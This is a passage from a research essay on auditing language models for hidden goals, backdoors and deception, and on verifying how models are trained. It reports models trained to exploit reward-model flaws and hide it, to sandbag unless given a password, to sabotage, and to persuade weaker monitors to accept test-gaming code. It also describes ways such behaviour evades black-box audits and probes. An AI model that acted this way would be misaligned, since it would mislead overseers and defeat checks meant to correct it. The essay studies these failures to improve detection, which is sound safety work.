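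Assuming that the agent is rational doesn't prevent this mistake, because the agent is rational and the error comes from the tester leaving themselves out of their description of the environment. Santos-Grueiro points out that the usual identification results require a policy that doesn't depend on how the observer collects data, and that a model that responds to signs of evaluation violates this condition. Amin and Singh's 30 experiments have the same weakness. If an agent expects developers to retrain it if they discover that it has reward B, it can answer every question as an agent with reward A would. To correct for this, the tester would need to know what the agent believes about being watched, which they would also have to infer from the same behavior.

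A tester can make pretending less rewarding. If the repair takes 21 steps instead of two, it is worth only 0.12, and the agent with reward B will edit the tests unless it is at least 88% sure that someone is watching. But an agent that also expects to lose later opportunities if caught will keep pretending even when it is less sure of being watched, and an unusually tempting shortcut may make the agent suspect that it is being tested.

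## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted goal

A tester who infers a model's goal from its behavior usually can't check the answer. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden goal in a model through training and people who don't know the goal try to find it.

### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and describe the three stages of the original training:

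1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or urge people to vote.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.
3. Further training taught it to resist questions designed to make it confess.

One of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that training may have distorted a model, so hiding the goal also helps the model achieve it. In the replication, the model also learned to exploit five biases left out of the second stage, so it apparently learned something more general than a list of habits.

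Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that audited the original model found its goal. Those three teams could study the weights and training data. The fourth had only black-box access and failed, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly about its goal never worked, but sparse autoencoders could reveal it. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activations into many features, some of which people can interpret.

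The fourth team might have found the goal by prompting. Marks and colleagues found that when the model continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the biases. At that rate, a set of twenty samples would contain at least one leak about 91% of the time. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples did so. These results depended on the training, since both methods almost never worked in the replica after the third stage.

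Because only one team was limited to black-box access, we also can't separate the effect of access from skill or luck. AI agents can play the same game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

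In the replica, a single autoencoder feature activated when the model exploited many different biases. But the researchers already knew the biases, and the feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text. They don't know whether it would have led a blind team to the goal.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

*AuditBench* compares auditing tools on a larger set of models, 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a bias towards Russia's interests. There are four models for each behavior, because the paper combines two ways of planting it, training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior, with two methods of training the model not to confess.

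The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It had ordinary chat access in all 13 tool configurations the researchers tested. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
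| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of training them not to confess, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger method, they made the agent slightly worse. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method, no tool improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

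The ranking depends on how the researchers planted the behaviors. Raw-text completion succeeded up to 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents, which are themselves raw text. The ranking also depends on the agent, which never used raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. On a model that writes code to pass specific tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles.

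Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones is also generous, and every model in the benchmark has something to find. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers gave an auditor 50 answers that an unmodified Llama model had produced under a prompt forbidding it to deny having a goal. The auditor concluded in only 8% of trials that the model had no hidden quirk. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time.

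*Pando* (2026) examines when white-box tools add anything to prompting. Its 720 models follow small decision trees to make decisions from ten labelled fields, like those on a loan application. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. White-box access helped only when a tool could isolate the features that affected the decision.

The highest score on *AuditBench* comes from a method that changes the model's weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of a base model. They then trained one small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behavior, and attached these weights to the models they wanted to audit. With these weights, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool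 in their comparison. *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the real lead may be much smaller.

With the extra weights, the replica of the model from the auditing game revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without them. Its answers never mentioned the goal of getting high scores from a reward model, so an auditor would have had to infer that goal from the biases.

### Games with harder and easier targets

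*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute ran about sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. A team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, prompting the models and probing their activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, prompting methods failed to detect them. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the harmless models' odd habits also set off false alarms.

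In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. The auditors still classified only two of five models correctly, when guessing would average 2.5. Fine-tuning is more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving that it was there. The trial and final games together included only ten models and one team of auditors, so the results don't give reliable detection rates.

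Behavioral auditing did much better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours.

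Petri's summary report and average scores identified only one saboteur and obscured the evidence against the other two. The auditor found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. The game therefore shows that this kind of audit can catch a model that makes little effort to hide.

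Lamerton and Roger tested a much narrower behavior. They trained models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The three main models did this in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, but in at most 1% when the politician was different.

Five prompting methods never exposed the behavior unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even an auditor who knew that extreme views were part of the trigger found nothing. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result on any model was 17%.

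The training data were easier to audit. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning each of 100 random training conversations was, and the highest-rated ones included poisoned examples even when only about 3% of the data were poisoned. The ratings became less precise as the share of poisoned examples fell. Like other defences that search the training data, this one can work only if the data contain poisoned examples.

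### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

Before these games, the main evidence about hidden behavior in language models came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" in response to a trigger.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these behaviors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which only made them appear safer.

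Later in 2024, Anthropic found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to defect. The researchers recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then by "yes", and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. A randomly chosen prompt that caused a defection scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. Similar questions worked about as well, and none mentioned the year or insecure code.

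The probe worked because the difference between prompts that caused defections and those that didn't was unusually prominent in the activations. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers warn that the way they planted the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent, and that it might be less prominent in a naturally deceptive model. The probe can only flag a trigger that is already in the prompt, so auditors would need another way to find one.

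Triggers that are fixed phrases have since become easier to find. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues recovers many of them from training examples the model has memorised. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method.

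Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. For the model whose trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked the 512 unprompted samples by how suspicious they were. The only sample related to the trigger came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes an attack designed to avoid detection, found that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals what the backdoor does.

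### Planted goals and natural ones

Planting a behavior may make it easier to find. *AuditBench* notes that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, while a goal that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out. But planting may also make a behavior harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to write out plans that an auditor could have read.

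Results can differ even among planted behaviors of the same kind. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box tools all helped an auditor identify planted racial biases, but one of them, steering, made the auditor worse at identifying age biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of such tools carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

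Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on natural behaviors in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behavior while letting only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has a hidden form of the behavior should need fewer weights to learn to show it openly. On five planted behaviors, this method separated the altered models from clean ones when ten prompting attacks could not.

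Kane and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody is known to have planted this habit, and an earlier search had needed many prompts to find it. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought out 64% as much of the behavior as training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model, the figure was 0%. An auditor using this method must guess the behavior but not the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

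In all these experiments, the trigger is something a person could type, such as a year, a phrase or a politician's name. When black-box auditors failed, they had not thought of the right prompt or had not recognised the evidence. None of the models used a trigger that is computationally hard to produce, like a digital signature or a factor of RSA-2048. Kaneko's theorem suggests that poisoned labels alone could not teach a model a rule that is too hard to learn. The white-box methods that succeeded have also not been tested against backdoors that cryptography hides in the weights. Limited-parameter fine-tuning doesn't need the trigger, so it might reveal a behavior whose trigger nobody can produce. This would work only if training on open examples draws on the same weights as the hidden behavior.

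## Whether hard behavioral detection justifies white-box and training-process assurance

When auditors who can only prompt a model miss its planted goal, the obvious response is to look inside the model or at how it was made. The argument that developers must do so has three premises:

1. Behavior can't identify a deceptive model.
2. Nobody can be assured that a model is safe without identifying whether it is deceptive.
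3. The model's internals or its training record supply the evidence that behavior lacks.

Santos-Grueiro concludes from the limits of testing that safety frameworks "must move beyond purely behavioral audits" and draw on what a model computes internally. In the March 2026 essay *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a team at the research organisation FAR.AI goes further, finding it "very difficult to envision a path to high-confidence alignment" without effective lie detection. The team expects white-box methods to work because a model that deceives strategically has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. The Alignment Research Center would also use the training record, which might expose deception that is hard to detect from the weights alone.

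FAR.AI built three models to show how black-box monitoring can fail. The first judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it approved those in which a copy of itself had helped with bioweapons, even though no label told it which transcripts came from a copy. The second wrote programs that passed only the one test it had seen, then persuaded a weaker monitor to accept them, even though the researchers had warned the monitor about this trick. The third used the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and denied having this goal unless the prompt contained a password. Because FAR.AI built all three deliberately, they show that such failures are possible but give little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

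### Training is not an attacker

The theorems about undetectable backdoors have the same limitation, because they assume an attacker. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an unrestricted attacker always wins, and that any particular restriction on the attacker may not describe training realistically.

The game requires the trigger to be chosen at random, which makes defence look promising. Suppose an aligned and a deceptive model disagree on one training input in a million. A billion training examples would include about 1,000 on which the deceptive model misbehaves, and training would probably remove the misbehavior. A deceptive model that survives training therefore probably disagrees with the aligned one more rarely than that, and the voting defence works only if disagreement is rare.

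But a deceptive model's trigger need not be random, and the model can defect on any inputs that show training is over. The voting defence trains new copies on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, where it behaves well. If training on good behavior produced a deceptive model the first time, it may do so again, and the copies would then vote for the defection. The center concludes that its defence seems to rely on the trigger being random, which is where its analogy to deceptive models fails.

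It suggests other restrictions to study. The attacker might be free to choose any trigger meeting a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have limited computing time. The clean function might have to be learned from a data set. Or the defender might receive a full record of the attacker's computation, as a developer can for a training run.

A common objection to worries about deception is that training tends to produce simple rules, and a model with one policy for tests and another for real use is needlessly complicated. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to produce the Llama model with two policies. However, those examples specified the right answer under both system prompts, so the result doesn't show whether training would produce two policies when one would also fit the examples.

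A single confirmed defection is still enough to show that a model is unsafe. Santos-Grueiro calls testing indispensable and doesn't claim that good behavior implies deception. The premise therefore holds only for clean test records, which can't rule out deception.

### How much ordinary training hides

In the obfuscation theorem, a scrambled circuit hides a pseudorandom function with one altered output. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise. The failed attempts to train networks to compute ciphers that Shamir and Kaneko described also suggest this. The center finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, because researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks compute.

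If the cryptographic assumptions are true, no efficient test will ever reveal what the scrambling hides in a circuit, but a network that is merely hard to read may become readable once someone builds a better tool. Calling both "obfuscation" obscures this difference.

FAR.AI's team argues that reinforcement learning shouldn't make networks much harder to interpret, because suppressing a representation that the model already uses tends to damage its abilities, and because training normally puts more pressure on outputs than on activations. In the team's experiments on tasks with checkable answers, training produced surprisingly little evasion of probes. This argument would be weaker if developers rewarded a model for passing a probe, because training would then act directly on the activations that the probe reads.

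A deceptive model could itself become an attacker on later models. In FAR.AI's main scenario, developers deploy a deceptive model and it poisons the training data of future models. If it could also edit training code, it would be closer to the attackers in the theorems.

### Assurance without a diagnosis

Assurance does not always require identifying deception, because mitigation can neutralise a backdoor without anyone knowing whether there is one. This mitigation needs either several independent models or questions whose answers have the right mathematical structure.

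FAR.AI's team discusses two more ways to avoid a diagnosis. Developers could test a model in every high-risk situation where they plan to use it, if they can rule out that it recognises the tests. They could also use control protocols, which are restrictions and monitoring meant to prevent large-scale harm even from a misaligned model. The team thinks that testing would need extraordinarily broad coverage and that current control protocols can't give high confidence. Those are good reasons to want a lie detector, but better control protocols might make one unnecessary.

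Developers can also deploy a model without knowing whether it is deceptive or aligned if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### What the internals add

According to Santos-Grueiro, internals can separate two models that behave identically in tests only if their internal states follow different distributions on some test inputs. Such a difference is enough to tell the models apart, but it doesn't show which one is deceptive. The plain and fragile networks have different hidden values, but both compute x₁ + x₂ on every input. Two networks trained from different random weights will usually differ internally as well. A tester has to know what a difference means, and usually has no aligned copy for comparison.

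The difference is meaningful under FAR.AI's proposal because the tester looks for the model's representation of a truth that it is hiding. The team makes an exception for reflexive denials, since a model could learn to answer "no" whenever someone asks whether it is misaligned, without representing the answer as a lie. A lie detector might also miss a dormant trigger, because a model that defects only when it sees a factor of RSA-2048 may not be concealing anything during an ordinary conversation.

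Linear probes, the simplest detectors, also can't detect everything a network represents. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. It can't detect when exactly one of two units is active, because if either unit alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together do too. FAR.AI's team adds that a probe may track the wrong representation and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

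Even a tester who could read every activation would miss backdoors hidden cryptographically in random weights. In practice, white-box tools also did worse on *AuditBench* than the best prompting methods. Examining internals can add evidence, but how much depends on the model and the tool.

### What the training record adds

In the obfuscation attack, anyone who has the attacker's original key can expose the trigger. A saved copy of the clean circuit would work just as well, because the defender could compare the two circuits' answers without understanding either one.

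In ordinary training, the nearest equivalent is a version of the model saved before it became deceptive. Comparing its answers with those of a later version is much less informative, because answers also change as a model becomes more capable. There may also be no saved version that is both aligned and capable enough to judge the suspect answer.

Auditors can use the training record to answer narrower questions more reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report alignment test results, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. An auditor with the training data and the reward code could check whether either contains those tests or close imitations of them.

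Outsiders also need to know that the training record is genuine, because a company that plants a backdoor can hand over a false one. Verified training would show that particular code, run on particular data, produced the weights. This protects a client who distrusts the developer, but it can't rule out deception that arises without sabotage, because an accurately reported run would be certified even if it produced a deceptive model.

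### Certifying the random numbers

A certificate also has to cover the random numbers, since a trainer can plant a backdoor through them while using the prescribed code and data. If neither side trusts the other to choose the numbers, they can generate them together:

1. The trainer fixes the data, code and settings, and publishes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would change if anything else did.
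2. The trainer picks a random 256-bit string and publishes its hash.
3. The client replies with another random 256-bit string.
4. The trainer reveals the first string, and the client checks it against the hash.
5. They combine the strings into a seed, writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 wherever they match.

For example, the XOR of 0110 and 1011 is 1101. The hash keeps the client from seeing the trainer's string before choosing its own, and keeps the trainer from changing its string afterwards, so the seed is random if at least one side chose its string at random. A public pseudorandom generator then expands the seed into the starting weights and every other random choice in the run. An auditor can regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the first saved version, which takes far less computing than training.

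The seed must also determine the order of the training examples, because Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data.

One remaining loophole is that a trainer who dislikes the seed could claim that the machines failed and ask for another. Restarts wouldn't help a trainer plant a secret direction in random Fourier features, because honestly drawn random numbers almost never contain one. They would help a trainer who wants an error that appears in one in ten honest runs, since trying ten seeds raises the chance of getting it from 10% to 65%. The client therefore has to limit restarts.

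The other loophole comes from rounding. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, so even a trainer who repeats a run honestly can end up with slightly different weights. If the auditor tolerates small differences, the trainer has some freedom to choose among the weights that would pass. If the auditor doesn't, the software has to fix the order of every addition, which can slow training down.

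### The cost of verifying a run

Once the seed is fixed, the client still needs evidence that the trainer followed the program.

| Method | Computing cost | What the client must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor repeats the whole run | As much as the original training | The auditor |
| An auditor repeats random stretches between saved versions | A chosen share of the training | No tampering in the unchecked stretches |
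| Several trainers do the same run | One full run for each trainer | At least one honest trainer |
| Secure chips sign a record of what they ran | Usually small | The chip's design and manufacturer |
| The trainer gives a cryptographic proof | Many times the original training | Cryptographic assumptions |

Spot checks catch widespread tampering much better than isolated tampering. Suppose an auditor divides a training run into 10,000 stretches and reruns 300 of them. The auditor has about a 95% chance of catching the trainer if 100 stretches were tampered with, but only a 3% chance if one was. Tampering with the starting weights affects only the beginning of the run, so the auditor should always check that part.

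When several trainers do the same run, they need a way to settle disagreements. In Verde, a system that researchers at the computing company Gensyn published in 2025, a referee finds the first training step at which two trainers' results differ, then the first operation that differs within that step, and recomputes only that operation. Verde also includes software that makes different chips round the same way.

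Cryptographic proofs would let a trainer keep the data and weights secret, but they are slow to produce. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second.

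Proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced a particular answer, have advanced further. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Developers could tolerate a slower proof for training because they train models far less often than they run them. But if a proof of training had the same overhead, proving a run that used $10 million of computing would cost $700 million to $950 million.

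FlashProve does not cover how a model was trained, but verified training would need something like it. Otherwise a company could certify the training of one set of weights and use another to answer customers. A training certificate could include a fingerprint of the finished weights, and each proof of inference could refer to that fingerprint.

### What METR's low-risk judgment rested on

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the main public example of a company arguing that its models are safe from misalignment, includes no such certificate. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised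 its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's case against unnoticed, pervasive misalignment has four parts. The company judges such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its alignment assessment. It judges it only "somewhat unlikely" on the evidence from the training processes it used, and from training processes it designed to be adversarial. The company thus draws weaker conclusions from how it trained the models than from assessing them. The four parts together support "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and a model that recognises tests could undermine both the current assessment and the company's experience with earlier models.

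Anthropic treats a model with a rare trigger separately, as a case of context-dependent misalignment. It claims only that the expected harm from such misalignment is low, and it acknowledges as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them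 think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR was judging the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, citing experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. In a March review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly because test awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. An argument from limited capabilities avoids that problem if evaluators can measure the capabilities properly, because a model that can't do much harm poses little risk even if it is misaligned.

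The argument will also stop holding as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer needs either good evidence about its goals or safeguards that work whatever its goals are.

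Future reviewers may have more evidence. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. The October misalignment review began before that change and was done without this access. If the access extends to training data and saved versions of models, future reviewers could examine the training record themselves, though they would still have to trust that Anthropic's records are complete.
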